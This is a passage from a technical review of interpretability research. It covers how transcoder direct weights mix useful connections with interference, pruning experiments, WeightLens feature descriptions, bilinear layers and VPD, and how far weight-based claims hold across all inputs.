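If $s = 1$, $w = 2$ and $p = 0.01$, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.99 when the promoted token comes next and lowers it by about 0.009 when any other token does. The weight therefore reduces the average loss if the promoted token comes next more than about once in 230 times.

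The researchers' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model predicts "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight makes the prediction slightly worse every time it has an effect, so it is interference by any reasonable definition. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second.

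The example doesn't depend on the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are tokens. So interference isn't just a result of learning the wrong features.

Large direct weights are misleading for some features but not others. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, which were helpful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, the largest weights promoted Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those weights down the list but left some harmful ones near the top.

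Another feature responds to newlines in code. It relies on attention to recognise code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from activating on them. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but attention carries an almost exactly opposite position signal, so the two sum to a roughly constant value. Someone who looked only at the position weights would wrongly conclude that the feature detects where a token is in the text.

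**Removing weights.** Turner and colleagues next removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage. But even with the ranking by effectiveness, keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, made its predictions much worse.

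In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful (they lowered the loss on average), 12.7% had no effect and about 40% were harmful (they raised it), although many of the averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. In each of the six groups of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

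Interference therefore harms the model's predictions, but only mildly compared with what the useful weights contribute. A harmful connection can't be removed on its own, because changing the underlying matrices would change many other connections too. Allowing some interference lets the model fit more useful connections into 256 dimensions.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives some evidence that removing interference could improve a network. It learned a ranking of the weights in a toy model like that of Olah and colleagues. The network reached a lower loss with only the top-ranked weights than with all of them.

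Turner and colleagues had hoped that filtering out interference would leave a short list of connections. They estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit would take 2.43% of the connection weights, or about 8 million, and preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. Both counts exceed the model's 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that better parts, such as groups of tokens that share a language or part of speech, would need fewer connections. Several features in their transcoder also had multiple unrelated meanings.

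The researchers used about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness and a billion to estimate helpfulness, while the model had trained on only 98 million. They don't expect these measures to scale well to frontier models, where less demanding ones such as TWERA may have to suffice.

### Describing features without a dataset

Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested a less demanding use of weights than finding full circuits, which was to describe what individual transcoder features respond to. Their method, WeightLens, finds tokens and earlier features whose direct weights to a feature are unusually large, at least 3 to 4.5 standard deviations from the average. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps those that activate the feature.

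This check matters because tokens can score high by chance. If a feature's scores for the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary followed a normal distribution, one or two would be more than four standard deviations above average even if no token had a real connection to the feature.

WeightLens found descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. On a sample of Gemma features, its descriptions were about as good as those based on large collections of text. WeightLens's descriptions were better at predicting what would activate a feature, but they more often missed other things that activated it.

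The method works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Such features were common in early layers but rare in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. To interpret the other features, the researchers had to go back to text data and trace which earlier tokens activated a feature through attention.

### How the other methods use data

Bilinear layers come closest to being describable without data, because their eigenvectors can be computed from the weights once someone chooses an output direction. In the digit classifiers, the leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of a single run.

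For language models, Pearce and colleagues took these directions from SAEs trained on text, but they also describe a method that doesn't require choosing directions in advance. It arranges all of a layer's weights in one large matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the output directions with the largest weights. They demonstrated this on a digit classifier. In a language model, large weights might again be poor evidence of what the model uses.

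VPD needs data much earlier, since it learns both its subcomponents and their causal importances from text. After training, the subcomponents are fixed, and one can calculate connections between them from the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for pairs of subcomponents in attention layers, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. Their "static interaction strength" depends on the dot product of the two write directions, adjusted for the distance between the tokens.

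Even this measure uses some data to set its sign. Reversing both directions of a rank-one subcomponent leaves it unchanged, since $uv^{\top} = (-u)(-v)^{\top}$, so the sign of the dot product is arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues "cheat slightly" by taking the sign of each subcomponent's average activation on tokens where it matters. They also expect superposition to produce more interactions between parts than the model needs. Turner and colleagues also expect interference between parameter components that communicate through the residual stream.

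Olah and colleagues describe another problem for parameter decomposition, which assumes that a network's weights are the sum of one part for each computation. Suppose a network must double each of two features, and it stores them as opposite directions in one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4. One could count the single weight as one shared part, but in other arrangements the computations share only some of their weights. The original weights may then not be such a sum.

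| Method | Data needed to find the parts | What is then fixed | Further use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | the layer's inputs and outputs | direct weights between features | separating useful weights from interference |
| Bilinear layers | none if the output directions are known | the layer's response along each direction | usually finding output directions inside language models |
| VPD | text, for parts and importances | pieces of the weight matrices | signs of connections and which parts an input needs |
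| Weight-sparse models | none after training | a small number of nonzero weights | finding the circuit for a task |
| Original neurons | none | each neuron's input and output weights | labelling neurons and tracing circuits |

### Which claims of input-independence hold up

A transcoder's direct weights are exactly the same on every input, but they describe the model only where the transcoder computes its output the way the MLP layer does. Bilinear layers avoid this limitation because their own weights can be analyzed directly, without a transcoder.

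With current transcoders, direct weights alone don't show how a model behaves in general. A large weight may be interference, or another path may cancel its effect. Direct weights are more useful for ruling connections out. If a weight is 0.01 and the earlier feature's activation never exceeds 10, that feature's direct contribution can't exceed 0.1 on any input, although many such contributions can add up.

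Direct weights can also point to a cause that a dataset doesn't contain, which researchers can then check by constructing an input. WeightLens does this with single tokens, and Dunefsky and colleagues combined direct weights with activations in a similar way in their blind case studies.

But a description that is correct on every input has to include interference weights, because they take effect whenever their features are active together. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights may be one cause of adversarial examples. A description short enough to read has to leave most of them out, and the best ways of choosing which to leave out depend on data. Olah and colleagues think one can probably ignore interference when checking whether a model is aligned, but they aren't fully convinced. The assumption seems weakest when the inputs are chosen by an attacker, who could look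 for combinations of features that rarely occur in ordinary text.
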